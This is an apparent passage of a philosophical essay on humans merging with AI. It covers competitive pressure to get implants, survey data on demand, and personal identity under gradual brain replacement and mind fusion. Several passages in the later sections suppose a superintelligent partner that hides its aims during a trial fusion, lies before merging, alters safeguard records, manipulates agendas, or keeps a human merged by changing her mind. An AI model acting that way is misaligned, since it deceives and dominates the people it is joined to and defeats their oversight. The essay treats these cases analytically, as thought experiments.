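The fourth premise treats irrelevance and extinction as equally bad. Merging looks attractive compared with extinction, but most people are not the best at anything important and still have lives they want to keep. Merging is also better than extinction only for someone who survives the merger. Schneider doubts that the person would, and if Schneider is right, someone who merges to save her life is mistaken about what merging would do.

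### Competition and ownership

Suppose the argument worked, and everyone did merge in order to keep up. It would still not follow that anyone was glad to.

Take two lawyers competing for the same clients. Each loses *c* by getting an implant, counting the money, the surgery and the loss of privacy. Being the only one with an implant is worth *b*, and being the only one without it means a loss of *b*. If neither has one, both are at zero. Suppose *b* is greater than *c*. If her rival has no implant, a lawyer gains *b* − *c* by getting one. If her rival has one, getting one too reduces her loss from *b* to *c*. So both get implants, neither has an advantage, and each is worse off by *c* than if they had both refused.

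The result changes if implants also make both lawyers better at their work. If that benefit is *a*, each lawyer ends up with *a* − *c*, and both are better off if *a* is larger than *c*. But they would have bought the implants whether or not *a* is larger. We therefore can't infer from universal adoption whether merging was good for the people who did it. The argument from competition shows only that they have a motive to merge.

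Defenders might answer that people have always learned useful skills under this kind of pressure. It is very hard to hold a job without being able to read, and few adults resent having learned. The pressure is similar, but nobody can switch off a person's ability to read because she has stopped paying for it, or change how it works overnight.

A company could do both of these things to an implant. Soon after Arbaugh's operation, some of the threads pulled out of his brain, and Neuralink's engineers had to rewrite their algorithms to give him back control of his cursor. The company used its power over the device to help him, but he didn't have that power himself. That would matter much more if the device were doing part of his thinking.

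The makers of the interface may also supply the AI. Neuralink is testing its implant with Grok, and OpenAI will work with Merge Labs on AI models for its interfaces. OpenAI expects these interfaces to depend on AI that can "interpret intent" from weak and noisy signals. Such software would have to decide what the user meant whenever her brain signals left it unclear. If she wanted to buy shoes but had no shop in mind, the company that made the software could profit from choosing the shop, and she might easily mistake the choice for her own.

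Regulators have ordinary remedies. They can require companies to support an implant for as long as someone wears it, and can give the wearer the right to choose which AI it connects to. Heart patients already trust their lives to pacemaker manufacturers, but those manufacturers have little reason to want a heart to beat differently, whereas many companies would like to change what people want. Musk hoped in 2018 that symbiosis would stop a few powerful owners from monopolizing intelligence, but if a handful of companies own the links, it could just as easily give them a new kind of monopoly.

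### Whether people want it

Only about a hundred people in the world have received an implanted brain-computer interface in clinical trials, according to Infobae. Because the trials are for people with serious medical conditions, this number is very weak evidence of wider demand. Arbaugh liked the idea of becoming a cyborg, but he also wanted to play video games again after eight years of paralysis. A healthy person would give up much more and gain much less. Will Biederman, the founder of Bridge Neurotech, says nobody really wants a hole in the head. He is selling an alternative to implants, so he has an interest in saying this, but it is hard to disagree with him.

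In the best-known survey on the question, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults in November 2021 about computer chip implants in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. In the results, published in March 2022, 78% said they would not want such an implant themselves and 20% said they would. Most (56%) thought widespread use would be a bad idea for society, 13% thought it would be a good idea, and the rest were unsure.

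People in the same survey were much more supportive of the technology as medicine, with 77% favouring brain implants to help paralysed people move. More than half said implants for better thinking would be more acceptable if users could turn the effects on and off, and more than half said the same of implants that needed no surgery. So part of the resistance is to surgery and permanence, which Merge Labs and Subsense hope to remove.

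Pew asked about faster thinking, not about joining one's mind to a superior one. Someone might welcome a quicker memory but be horrified by a merger. Pew's respondents also answered a year before ChatGPT appeared and more than two years before Neuralink implanted its device in a person, so their answers reflect what Americans thought when both possibilities seemed remote.

Older experiments help explain why people might accept some enhancements and refuse others. In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked healthy young people whether they would take drugs to improve various traits. Participants were much more reluctant to improve traits they saw as fundamental to who they were, such as feeling at ease with others, than traits like memory. Participants' moral views predicted whether they wanted a drug to be legal, but not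 whether they would take it themselves.

These were hypothetical pills, not brain implants, but the result suggests that people would be most reluctant to accept the kind of merger that changed them most. They would object less to a link that improved their recall than to one that altered what they cared about.

The reluctance was also easy to reduce. When advertisements presented a drug as enabling people to be who they really were, instead of improving who they were, people became more interested in changing fundamental traits and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones. Kurzweil's talk of expanding who we are ought to put people off, but his line about merging the smartphone with the brain ought to work better, because it makes the change sound like a more convenient version of something they already carry. OpenAI likewise describes brain-computer interfaces as a "natural,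 human-centered way" to interact with AI.

What people say they want may therefore not predict what they will do. Hardly anyone thirty years ago would have agreed to carry a device that tracked their movements all day, but people bought phones one at a time, for reasons that had nothing to do with tracking. Merging could happen the same way. A man might get an implant after a stroke, keep it when he recovers because it is handy, and later add an AI because his colleagues have one. He might earlier have told Pew, sincerely, that he would never want a chip to make him think faster.

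Surveys can also overstate how many people would merge. The 20% who told Pew that they would want an implant did not have to face surgery, pay for it or sign a contract. Some of them would surely change their minds if they did. Surveys can show which features make people hesitate, such as surgery, permanence and changes to the self, but they give little idea of how many people would eventually merge. That will depend on what each small step offers and whether people who refuse it lose their jobs.

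## Replacing the brain part by part

Someone who merges with AI in small steps may never face a decision that looks like a matter of life and death. In *Future Minds*, Schneider (2008) describes a woman who keeps adding chips to her brain over several centuries. The first few decades of additions make her "posthuman", Bostrom's word for a being whose basic capacities far exceed those of present humans. Unenhanced people seem intellectually disabled to her. By 2600, almost all of her is engineered, and the only real difference between her and an AI is that she was once an ordinary human.

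In later versions of the story, she shops at the Center for Mind Design. Schneider's menu for the shop includes "Human Calculator", a chip that gives astonishing mathematical ability, and "Hive Mind", a chip that lets the customer experience the innermost thoughts of loved ones. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, add "Merge", a bundle that gradually moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Even if the surgery is safe, the chips work as promised and nobody hacks them, the customer still has to ask whether she will still exist to enjoy them.

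### How she could die without knowing it

Schneider's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An enhancement benefits the customer only if she still exists afterwards.
2. She still exists only if she has kept her essential properties, meaning those she can't lose without ceasing to exist.
3. Philosophers disagree about which properties these are.
4. On some credible theories, enough enhancement would remove one of them.
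5. So the customer may be paying to end her own life.

The second premise applies to ordinary objects too. In Schneider's example, an espresso machine survives being switched off but not being melted down.

If the customer didn't survive the upgrade, she would get no warning. Whoever walked out of the shop would have her memories and habits, answer to her name, and sincerely report that the upgrade had gone well. Turner and Schneider point out that we can't expect a person and her exact duplicate to behave differently, because the duplicate would probably also believe that she was the original. The customer therefore can't learn much by talking to people who have already bought Merge, because they would all say they had survived whether or not they had.

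Schneider can argue for caution without knowing which theory of persons is true, as long as a theory on which the customer dies is credible enough to worry about. How much to worry depends on what the customer has to lose. In an interview with John Horgan, *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Schneider says that if she had a month to live because of a brain tumour, she might try some brain chips and hope for the best. A healthy woman of thirty who did the same would risk losing fifty years of life.

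### The problem of duplicates

Patternists would tell the customer not to worry, because her pattern of information processing will continue in the new hardware. Schneider thinks this view of persons is mistaken.

One difficulty for patternism is how much the pattern can change before the person no longer survives. Schneider thinks that, on this view, deleting a few bad chess habits might be harmless and erasing a whole childhood would be fatal, but she finds cases in between unclear, such as erasing the memory of a bad relationship. Most upgrades to superintelligence probably fall in between. Patternists could reply that ordinary forgetting has unclear cases too, and nobody rejects the concept of memory because of them.

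Duplicates are a more serious problem. An extract from Schneider's book *Artificial You* in Nautilus uses an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to load his pattern into an android. He expects to wake up as the android. Instead he climbs out of the scanner as ill as before, while the android starts a new life. If having Jake's pattern were enough to be Jake, both would be Jake, but they are two different people.

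Now suppose the scan had destroyed Jake's brain. The android would be the same, built in the same way. If he isn't Jake when the original survives, it is hard to see how killing the original could make him Jake.

Chalmers gives a version of this argument and considers several ways out. A person might survive as whoever continues him most closely, in which case the android is Jake only if the man in the scanner dies. This makes Jake's survival depend on what happens to somebody else's body. A technician who spared the man in the scanner would stop the android from being Jake. Chalmers thinks optimists do better to treat the scan as fission, like Parfit's case of a patient whose two hemispheres go into two heads. Jake would then have what matters in survival twice over, though he would be identical with neither successor.

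Schneider tries a different fix in Nautilus, suggesting that a person may need both her pattern and a continuous path through space and time. The man who climbs out of the scanner has such a path, while the android's history would jump suddenly from one body to another. This explains why the android isn't Jake, but it also means that nobody survives by uploading, so the company can't provide the service it was selling.

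The repair doesn't rule out Merge so easily. If the customer gets her new parts one at a time, she follows a single path from entering the shop to the final upgrade, and no scanner produces a second candidate for being her, so Schneider needs another reason to think that she dies.

### One per cent a month

Chalmers describes a man called Dave whose doctors replace 1% of his brain each month with silicon circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. After 100 months no brain tissue is left. His argument that Dave survives is simple:

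1. Dave survives each replacement of 1%.
2. If he survives each replacement, he survives all of them.
3. So he survives the replacement of his whole brain.

Anyone who thinks that one of the replacements kills Dave has to say which one. Chalmers observes that the doctors could also replace smaller pieces, down to single neurons, and that it is hard to believe the loss of one neuron could kill someone. People lose neurons all the time and survive.

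Chalmers also argues that Dave would stay conscious. If Dave's experience faded as silicon replaced more of his brain, he would at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely describing the colours of a sunset. He would be badly wrong about his own experience although nothing in his thinking had malfunctioned. Chalmers finds this implausible, and finds it even less plausible that replacing one tiny component would end all of Dave's experience at once. If Dave stays awake throughout, he has a single unbroken stream of consciousness, which Chalmers considers an extremely strong reason to think he survives.

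Chalmers then imagines the doctors working faster, over hours, minutes and finally seconds. He is reasonably confident that Dave survives the slow version and much less sure about replacing the whole brain at once. He therefore calls gradual replacement the safest form of uploading, but he is comparing it with other ways of leaving the brain behind, not with keeping it.

Schneider considers almost the same procedure, with a doctor replacing 1% of the customer's neurons at each visit, and reaches the opposite conclusion:

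1. A copy of the customer built elsewhere from new matter is not the customer.
2. Once the doctor has replaced all her neurons, she too consists of new matter, so she is like the copy.
3. So she is not the original customer either.
4. But after the first 1% she clearly was, and it is absurd to pick a percentage at which she stopped.
5. So there is something deeply wrong with patternism.

Both philosophers deny that any particular percentage of replacement is fatal, but they disagree about what has happened to the patient by the end. Chalmers reasons forward from the first visit, when the patient is obviously still herself, while Schneider reasons backward from the last visit, when the patient resembles a copy.

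Schneider's second premise is weak as it stands. Ordinary people replace most of their matter over the years and survive, as Kurzweil points out, so new matter can't be what disqualifies the copy. The more plausible problem is that somebody built the copy separately, with no continuous path back to the customer. The gradually rebuilt customer has such a path, so she passes the standard Schneider herself proposes for Jake.

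Schneider gives a better reason in her later work: a person may need a living brain. She told Horgan that if this is so, someone who replaces too much of her brain with microchips will at some point kill herself, which she calls "brain drain". She and Chalmers really disagree here, because his first premise assumes that a part that does the same job is as good as the tissue it replaces. If living tissue is essential, each operation removes a little of what keeps Dave in existence, however well the new part works.

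On this view, there need not be an exact moment of death. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, the heap eventually disappears, though no single grain makes the difference. Dave might likewise die gradually, with a long period in which there was no clear answer to whether he still existed. Chalmers objects that the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain might then be slowly killing all of us too. But a defender of the living brain can reply that a neuron is still a living neuron after it replaces its worn-out molecules, whereas Dave has one neuron fewer each time the doctors replace one with a circuit.

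So the argument about percentages can't settle the matter for either side. Chalmers has shown that it would be odd for Dave to die at any particular step, but this doesn't rule out his dying gradually across fifty steps.

Turner and Schneider describe a "chip test", in which surgeons replace tissue that supports consciousness with a chip and see whether patients report losing some of their experience. If a patient stopped seeing colours after the operation, that would be good evidence against the chip. But if a chip reproduced the old tissue's function perfectly, the patient would report no change whether or not she had lost anything, so the test can't show that such a chip preserves experience. It also wasn't meant to show whether the patient is still the same person.

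### What bodily theories imply

If Schneider is right to worry about the body, it matters which part of it a person needs. Turner and Schneider consider the view that a person is essentially her brain and body and that her thought can't move to another material. On that view, Merge is fatal because it replaces the brain.

Animalism gives less predictable results. Sauchelli suggests that an organism persists as long as enough of its internal organization continues, even if its parts change. He imagines people replacing everything except the upper brain or nervous system with artificial material because the environment has become too harsh. Their minds continue as before, but an animalist must say they have all died, since so little of each organism is left.

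Another customer might do the reverse, replacing only the parts of her brain that do her thinking and keeping her brainstem, heart and lungs. The organism goes on breathing and digesting, so an animalist should say that she survives, even if the chips run somebody else's personality. This is strange reassurance for someone worried about losing herself, which may be why people who fear brain implants rarely describe that fear in terms of bodily functions.

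Philosophers' verdicts on such cases tend to follow their theories. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, philosophers considered teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of those who favoured a psychological account, 67% thought the person would survive and 22% thought she would die. Of those who favoured a biological account, 12% thought she would survive and 70% thought she would die. The survey didn't cover gradual brain replacement.

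### Replies to Schneider

In *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*, Coseru (2024) accepts Schneider's point about duplicates but thinks the puzzle starts from a mistaken assumption, that something can't change and remain itself. He prefers to regard organisms as processes. A process such as a storm or a conversation exists by changing, so there is no need to find a fixed core.

This makes it easier to understand how a person survives ordinary life, but it offers the customer little reassurance. Coseru stresses that living things produce, organize and regulate themselves, whereas a chip depends on factories, maintenance and a power grid. If a person is a living process of this kind, Merge would replace it with something that other people have to keep running. But a man with a pacemaker also depends on a factory, and he is alive. Defenders of the process view still have to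 say how much of this dependence is too much, which is Schneider's earlier problem about percentages.

A more radical answer is that there is no fact about whether the customer survives. Schneider credits this option to the sociologist James Hughes (not the Paul Hughes of the 1998 debate). In *The Future of Death*, a paper mainly about people frozen in the hope of later revival, Hughes argues that the boundaries people draw around the self are arbitrary and reflect their interests and purposes. If so, asking whether the customer "really" survives is like asking whether a club that has changed its name, rules and members is really the same club.

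Hughes expects the law to treat a revived patient as a new person if too little of the old psychology remains, and he suggests that people might specify in advance whether they want to be revived in that case. Schneider's customer could similarly tell the shop which memories and commitments to preserve, and to stop if it can't. This would protect what she cares about even if nobody ever settles the question of identity. But it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks there is a fact about whether the customer herself will wake up, and that the customer could be wrong about it.

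Turner and Schneider advise humility about theories of the self and recommend against replacing brain tissue. They think artificial parts should supplement an intact brain, and that regulators should require sellers to tell customers about the dispute over identity, much as patients now often see a counsellor before genetic testing. Keeping the brain is a sensible precaution because the customer then survives on more of the competing theories. But it may offer little protection if the additions become powerful enough. A brain that contributes one thought in a million plays almost no part in the person's thinking, even if it is physically intact. Turner and Schneider concede that a person might not survive additions that are too radical, even if no brain tissue is replaced.

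### Counting the links that remain

Chalmers's main argument also doesn't address enhancement. Dave's circuits do exactly what his neurons did, so after 100 months he is no cleverer than before, whereas Schneider's customer is paying to become different. Chalmers thinks she too could survive a complete overhaul of her mind if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. This raises the question of how much continuity counts as reasonable.

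In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit offered a rough measure of psychological connectedness. A person today is strongly connected to the same person tomorrow if there are at least half as many direct psychological links between them as hold over a normal day in the life of nearly every actual person. Parfit admitted that no precise threshold could be plausible.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the customer buys one upgrade a day, and each preserves 90% of the links that remained after the last one. After *n* upgrades, the share of the original links still in place is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times:

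| Upgrades | Direct links to the original customer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 6 | about 53% |
| 7 | about 48% |
| 22 | about 10% |

Each day she keeps 90% of the previous day's links, far more than the half needed for strong connectedness. An unbroken chain of strong connectedness therefore runs from the first stage to the last, which makes her psychologically continuous with the woman who first entered the shop. But after the seventh upgrade, fewer than half of the original links remain, so she is no longer strongly connected to that woman.

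On a psychological account that requires only continuity, the customer survives, just as the old woman who has forgotten her life as a student does. But Parfit considered connectedness more important than continuity. If he was right, the customer has much less reason to look forward to the life of her twenty-second version than to that of her second, even though nobody dies along the way.

The measure also implies that survival can depend on how quickly the upgrades are installed. If the customer had all seven installed in one day, she would keep only 48% of her links over that day, and the chain would break. She would survive if they were installed on separate days, although the person at the end of the week might be exactly the same either way. This is hard to believe, which is a good reason to treat Parfit's threshold as a convention and pay more attention to how many links remain, and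 which ones. Losing 10% of her links might mean forgetting a lot of old phone numbers or no longer loving her children.

Upgrades could add psychological links as well as cut them. Turner and Schneider suggest that a device that recovered forgotten memories would strengthen connectedness, as a diary might for someone with Alzheimer's disease. They are less sure that it would help on a narrative account of identity. If the device also arranged the customer's memories into a story, she would have a fuller autobiography but would not have written it herself.

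### Whether it would be good for her

If the customer does survive, Bostrom's *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) gives reasons to think the change could be very good for her. People already value the capacities to stay healthy, to think, and to feel and respond emotionally, and they work hard to protect and improve them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the most a human can now have of each were also the best amount to have. Someone with a far greater capacity for music or friendship might enjoy things we cannot imagine, just as a small child cannot imagine enjoying a long novel.

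Bostrom suggested that a person would keep most of what matters in identity if she changed gradually and by her own choice, gained new capacities without losing old ones, and kept her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships. Schneider's customer could meet these conditions by choosing carefully what to buy.

The best reply to Bostrom is that more of something can be good without vastly more of it being good. Turner and Schneider worry that a chip giving constant access to old memories would encourage people to live in the past. They also worry that faster thinking could bring more suffering, if Buddhists are right that suffering comes from thinking. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought an immortal life would become tedious. Schneider, who was once his student, told Horgan that she doubts we can predict how immortality would feel and would love the chance to find out.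 Her curiosity is reasonable if she can stop when she has had enough.

None of this refutes Bostrom, who makes only the plausible claim that some posthuman lives would be very good. But the customer has to choose a particular upgrade, and she can't tell from his argument whether it leads to one of those lives.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar objects to radical enhancement for a different reason. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he argues that it would change a person so much that she would rightly value her experiences and achievements differently, cutting her off from what she now cares about. He defends moderate enhancement and argues that many common objections to enhancement are really objections to too much of it.

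Suppose the customer has played the violin in an amateur quartet for twenty years and loves it. After the upgrade, she can play anything perfectly at first sight, and her friends' playing sounds like noise to her. She may be delighted with her new abilities, but that delight belongs to someone who no longer loves the quartet, so it is doubtful that it gives her a reason to go ahead now.

The best reply to Agar is that growing up also makes people lose interest in things they love. A six-year-old boy who loves toy trains might be horrified to learn that he will one day find them dull, but nobody thinks he should refuse to grow up. Agar could answer that the boy has few settled commitments and that his friends will outgrow their trains at about the same time, whereas the violinist has spent half her life on her commitments and the people around her would not be changing with her.

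But adults also choose changes that remake their values. People have children or move to another country knowing that they will care about different things afterwards, and this isn't always foolish. They usually keep enough of their old attachments to understand why they made the choice. Agar's objection is therefore much stronger against some upgrades than others. A better memory for scores might leave the violinist's love of the quartet alone. A gap in ability between her and the other players needn't destroy that love either. A chess grandmaster can happily spend an afternoon losing to her granddaughter because she cares more about the girl than about the chess. So before the violinist buys an upgrade, she should find out whether she would still care about her friends afterwards.

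## Fusing two minds of unequal power

A chip that improves the violinist's memory has no memories of its own. If she joined her mind to another, the other mind would bring its own past, opinions and plans, some of which would clash with hers. She would have to ask how much of herself she would keep and who would win when the two disagreed.

### Parfit's fusion case

In *Personal Identity* (1971), Parfit imagined two people whose bodies grow into one while they are unconscious. One person wakes up and can keep all the memories of both. Parfit had already imagined dividing his own mind during an exam to work on two calculations, and remembering both calculations when it reunited.

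The fused person would seem to remember two childhoods. Since it may be true by definition that people can remember only their own experiences, Parfit used a broader concept, "q-memory". Someone q-remembers an experience if she has a belief about it that feels like a memory, somebody had the experience, and her belief depends on it in the way an ordinary memory would. The fused person might q-remember a wedding and have to work out which of the two original people had been the bride.

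Tastes and aims are harder to combine. Parfit imagines that he likes the architect Palladio and intends to visit Venice, while his partner likes the painter Giotto and intends to visit Padua. The new person will have both tastes and both plans, because they are compatible. But Parfit also hates red hair and always votes Labour, while his partner loves red hair and always votes Conservative. If these opposing preferences are equally strong, they cancel out, and the new person is indifferent to red hair and has no settled party. If one is stronger, it survives in a weaker form.

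Parfit thought it was less absurd to call fusion death than to say the same of an operation that puts each hemisphere of a patient's brain into a different head. Both people who wake from that operation are just like the patient, whereas the fused person isn't entirely like either of the originals. But he pointed out that many people welcome treatments that change their character or desires, and that only "the very self-satisfied" would think of such changes as death. People could also choose a partner for fusion as carefully as they choose a spouse, perhaps after a "trial fusion" to check that they are compatible. He concluded that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive, so what matters in survival comes in degrees.

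Both comparisons are weaker when the partner is a superintelligence. A shy man who has therapy chooses to become less shy, but in a fusion the partner's character determines many of the changes. A woman choosing a husband is judging somebody of roughly her own abilities, whereas a much more intelligent partner could easily behave well throughout the trial if it had something to hide.

Parfit's treatment of conflicting traits also has a harsher result for unequal partners. He gave no formula, but if opposing desires subtract and the partner's is a thousand times as strong as hers, the fused person would have 99.9% of the partner's desire and none of hers. This needn't happen in every disagreement, because a brilliant mind might not care much about red hair. But her desires would disappear wherever they opposed something the partner wanted in proportion to its abilities.

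### What the theories of identity imply

Sotala and Valpola use the name "Albob" for the mind that results from fusing Albert and Bob. The simplest psychological account implies that Albob is both Albert and Bob, and therefore that Albert and Bob were the same person before they met, which is false.

The criterion Parfit sketched in 1971 avoids this by adding a condition. An earlier and a later person are the same if they are psychologically continuous and neither is continuous with anyone else alive at the other's time. Albob is also continuous with Bob, who was alive at the same time as Albert, so Albert isn't Albob. By the same reasoning, neither is Bob. Both men have ceased to exist, even though Albob may have kept most of what they cared about. Results of this kind made Parfit doubt that identity is what matters.

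On David Lewis's view, two people can share a body, so neither Albert nor Bob dies when they fuse. Lewis treats a person as a series of momentary stages, and Albert and Bob are two series that share every stage from the fusion onward. The lecture notes *Survival and Identity* explain that we can still count one person after the fusion if we count by the stages that exist at that moment.

For an animalist, joining the thinking parts of two brains leaves two organisms and therefore two people. In *Combining Minds*, Roelofs (2015) points out that this would change if the link also joined their brainstems, so that one system controlled the breathing, heartbeat and sleep of both bodies. An AI has no brainstem to share, so on this view a woman who fused with one would survive, like the customer who replaced only the thinking parts of her brain.

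Roelofs rejects the idea that only one partner survives a fusion, because choosing which one would be arbitrary. With unequal partners, there would be a reason to choose one. If Albert and Bob fused into Albob, and nearly everything Albob thought and did resembled Bob, people would naturally say that Bob had absorbed Albert.

### How two brains might become one

The most direct method would be to link two brains as nerve fibres already link the two halves of one. Sotala and Valpola estimate that there are 200 to 250 million of these fibres and that fusion would take at least millions of connections. Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes amount to roughly one for every 200,000 fibres. Cutting the fibres seems to leave a patient with two minds, so Sotala and Valpola expect that connecting two brains would produce one mind, with a single focus of attention and access to what both people knew. If someone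 later removed the link, each person would probably lose access to the other's knowledge, except for what had passed across while they were joined.

They prefer a slower method, in which each person first acquires an exocortex and the two exocortices are then connected. This depends on three assumptions about the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does much of its thinking:

- All of the cortex runs variations of one basic procedure, so engineers would not have to copy hundreds of different ones. When surgeons redirected signals from the eyes to the hearing area of young animals, that area developed visual representations.
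- Scientists understand attention well enough to build something that takes part in it. In the "biased competition" model, each area of the cortex has rival interpretations of its input, and signals from other areas favour one of them. The areas influence one another until most of them represent the same thing, which is what the person attends to.
- The cortex can move information from place to place. Long-term memories, for example, form in a structure called the hippocampus and gradually settle in the cortex.

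If all three are true, an exocortex could slowly take over from an ageing brain without the person feeling her thoughts move. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that the first assumption is disputed. Adult brains are less adaptable than young ones, and an adult who loses the area responsible for colour vision may never see colours again. Sotala and Valpola expect the brain and the exocortex to need months or even years to learn each other's signals. Their evidence concerns devices that behave like cortex, so it doesn't show that a brain could join in the same way with an AI that works differently.

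An ordinary brain seems able to support only one conscious train of thought, because two would interfere with each other. Sotala and Valpola think an exocortex could keep several trains of thought separate while pooling their memories. Albert and Bob could then still think separately, each with access to everything the other had learned.

Whether the merged mind has one centre of attention or two could be crucial for the weaker partner. If it has one, and biased competition decides what it attends to, the side that sends more signals will usually win. A far more capable partner might then determine nearly everything the merged mind thought about without meaning to dominate. With two centres, the weaker partner would at least have her own train of thought, but most of the memories she drew on would be her partner's. Sotala and Valpola leave open whether memories can pass between minds without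 also transferring values.

### Why anyone would want it

Sotala and Valpola's best example is an economist who joins minds with a physicist. An idea in physics might solve a problem in economics, but neither of them can see this alone, and the economist doesn't know which questions to ask. If they shared their knowledge, the connection could simply occur to them.

Fusion could also make people more trustworthy. Members of a group are often tempted to let the others do the work, but two minds with the same desires would not be. Sotala and Valpola suggest that minds with different aims might merge as a kind of treaty, each agreeing to pursue the other's aims along with its own. A mind devoted to Finland's economic interests could probably make this bargain with one devoted to Sweden's, and once they had merged, neither could betray the other. Other people might merge out of curiosity or love.

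Some of these mergers would go wrong. Two minds that both want to promote communism might discover, after merging, that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Sotala and Valpola also note that a person may hold secrets that friends told her but never agreed to share with her new partner.

It is harder to see what a superintelligence would gain, since it might already know more economics than the economist. *Closer to One*, a short forum post (amelia, 2025), suggests that it would want people's memories so that it could understand those people without relying on what they chose to reveal. But Sotala and Valpola treat copying memories as something a mind could do while keeping its own thought processes, so a superintelligence could copy the memories it wanted without giving anyone a say in its decisions.

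Either party to the treaty can still lie before the merger, even though neither can betray the other afterward. Sotala and Valpola imagine enemies creating flawed minds to join and damage a collective. Two minds of similar ability could examine each other for such tricks, but a human would have to rely largely on what the superintelligence chose to show her.

### From linked couples to a single mind

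Zohny and Savulescu (2024), in *When Two Become One*, consider how doctors should treat patients who have partly merged with another person. They discuss mergers between two consenting people, not mergers with AI. Their main example is Sarah, who wears a band of electrodes that recognizes a few of her thoughts, such as "I love you", and sends them to her partner's earpiece in a copy of her voice. While she talks to her therapist, a warm feeling in her palm signals that he is imagining holding her hand.

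Sarah and her partner are only slightly more merged than "connected companions", Zohny and Savulescu's name for an ordinary modern couple who text and call each other. A "harmonized pair" can sometimes pass thoughts and emotions directly to each other, but they choose when to do so and remain two people. In a "singular duo", the two have merged into one psychology, with thoughts and preferences derived from both.

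Zohny and Savulescu suggest several ways to tell how far a merger has gone, besides how much thought and experience the couple share. A deeper merger lasts longer, is more stable, leaves each person less control, and makes each depend on the other's brain to remember or feel certain things. The two may also come to think of themselves as one. Speed matters too, because a sudden enough merger could be a kind of death.

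They worry that one person could be "locked out" while the other decided what the merged pair said and did. Domination could also be much harder to notice. Suppose that whenever Sarah begins to doubt the relationship, her partner secretly stimulates her brain to make her feel more attached to him. She would think the feeling was her own. Zohny and Savulescu point out that the technology might also help victims, because ordinary coercion often leaves no record, whereas the law could require a brain link to record how each person uses it. Such a record is a good safeguard between two people of similar ability, but it would do less to restrain a partner that could alter it or influence Sarah through the signals she had agreed to receive.

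Zohny and Savulescu think that someone who wants to leave a merger should probably be free to do so. They also consider an advance directive, a document in which a person states beforehand what others should do if she changes. She could use it to ask to be disconnected if the merger altered her deepest values. But after such a change she might no longer want to leave, and they admit that advance directives are not well suited to resolving this conflict. A stronger partner that wanted her to stay could keep her in the merger just by changing her mind.

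### A partner a thousand times as capable

One proposal for settling conflicts between merging minds is to give each side influence in proportion to its strength. Scott Alexander, quoted in LessWrong's *Values handshakes*, describes two superintelligences, one that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and one that wants to fill it with thumbtacks. Instead of fighting a ruinous war, they could merge into one superintelligence that holds both sets of values, weighted perhaps by each side's chance of winning. Each would get about what it could have expected from the war, without the destruction.

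As an illustration, suppose a woman has one unit of mental capacity and merges with an AI that has 1,000. Her share is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. What this is worth depends on what they are dividing:

- If they divide capacity, she gets one unit out of 1,001, exactly what she had before.
- If they divide decisions by taking turns, she makes about 10 out of every 10,000.
- If they vote on every decision, with votes weighted by capacity and by how much each side cares, she prevails only when the AI is almost indifferent.

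Her share would also shrink if the AI improved. If its capacity doubled every year and hers stayed the same, she would have about one part in a million after ten years. Alexander's bargain could give her an even smaller share at the start, because it reflects what each side could win in a fight. Her chance of defeating a superintelligence might be far below one in a thousand.

Now suppose they agree to equal shares. If they divide capacity, each gets 500.5 units, so the AI gives up almost half of what it had and she gets about 500 times as much as before. If they divide influence over aims, the AI gives up every aim that she opposes as strongly as it holds it, because the two attitudes cancel out, as Parfit's views on red hair did. The AI might accept this because it cared about her or because its makers had designed it to, but it would have little reason to accept if it only wanted to achieve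 its own aims.

Someone would also have to enforce the agreement. Before the merger, a regulator could refuse to allow the connection until engineers had built equal shares into the system. Afterwards, the person who had merged could hardly police the agreement herself. Outside inspectors could check the hardware, but the AI could still get its way with exactly half the votes if it decided which questions came up and how to describe the options.

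Sotala and Valpola's guarantee against betrayal doesn't solve this problem. It works if the human's and the AI's aims have truly become one, but an AI that has kept its own aims and controls most of the merged mind can break the agreement from within.

### Whether a small share is enough

A share of 0.1% is the fraction of the merged mind that comes from her, and it can be that small even if most of her survives. A novel in a library of 1,001 books is about a thousandth of the collection but still has all its pages. Parfit's test of connectedness counts the links between her and the later mind, so she could easily pass it if the merged mind kept most of her memories, intentions and character.

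Memories are the easiest of these to keep. Suppose she had planned to look after her elderly father. The merged mind might remember the plan perfectly and never visit him. The link Parfit had in mind would then be missing, because it requires the later person to act on the earlier intention. Someone with a tiny share of control could therefore keep all her memories even though most of her intentions are never carried out.

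A small share of control does not always destroy agency, however. A voter in a country of 50 million has far less than 0.1% of the say in its elections, but she can still run her own life because most of her decisions never come to a vote. Reserving some decisions for the weaker partner alone, such as where her body goes and whom she speaks to, would protect her in the same way. Partners in a harmonized pair keep this kind of control. If they merged so completely that they controlled every thought jointly, a guaranteed 0.1% share would be worth much less to the weaker partner than a vote is to a citizen.

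amelia offers a more cheerful comparison. Between 20% and 40% of the Neanderthal genome survives, scattered in small pieces among living people, and she doesn't feel that her "inner Neanderthal" is trapped. But genes don't feel anything, and no Neanderthal is left inside her to object. The comparison can't tell us whether a woman who merged with a superintelligence would still be there.

### A person inside a larger person

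Roelofs argues that she could be. In the thought experiment, Martians implant radio electrodes in two people's brains and add connections over months or years, until the brains are as closely linked as the two halves of one. At first the link is like a pager, and one person might see lights whenever the other thinks hard about maths. The two people learn to interpret these signals, and perhaps to hide their thoughts behind a "poker brain".

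Roelofs describes four possible outcomes. In merging, a single mind controls both bodies and clearly continues both people. In domination, the single mind continues only one of them, who has in effect colonized the other's brain. In dissociation, the two stay separate by putting up psychological barriers. In dissolution, the experience destroys them both. Roelofs thinks the result would depend largely on temperament, with domination likely if one person were aggressive and the other deferential. A great difference in ability could also lead to domination, because the stronger partner would learn to read and influence the weaker one long before the weaker one could do the same.

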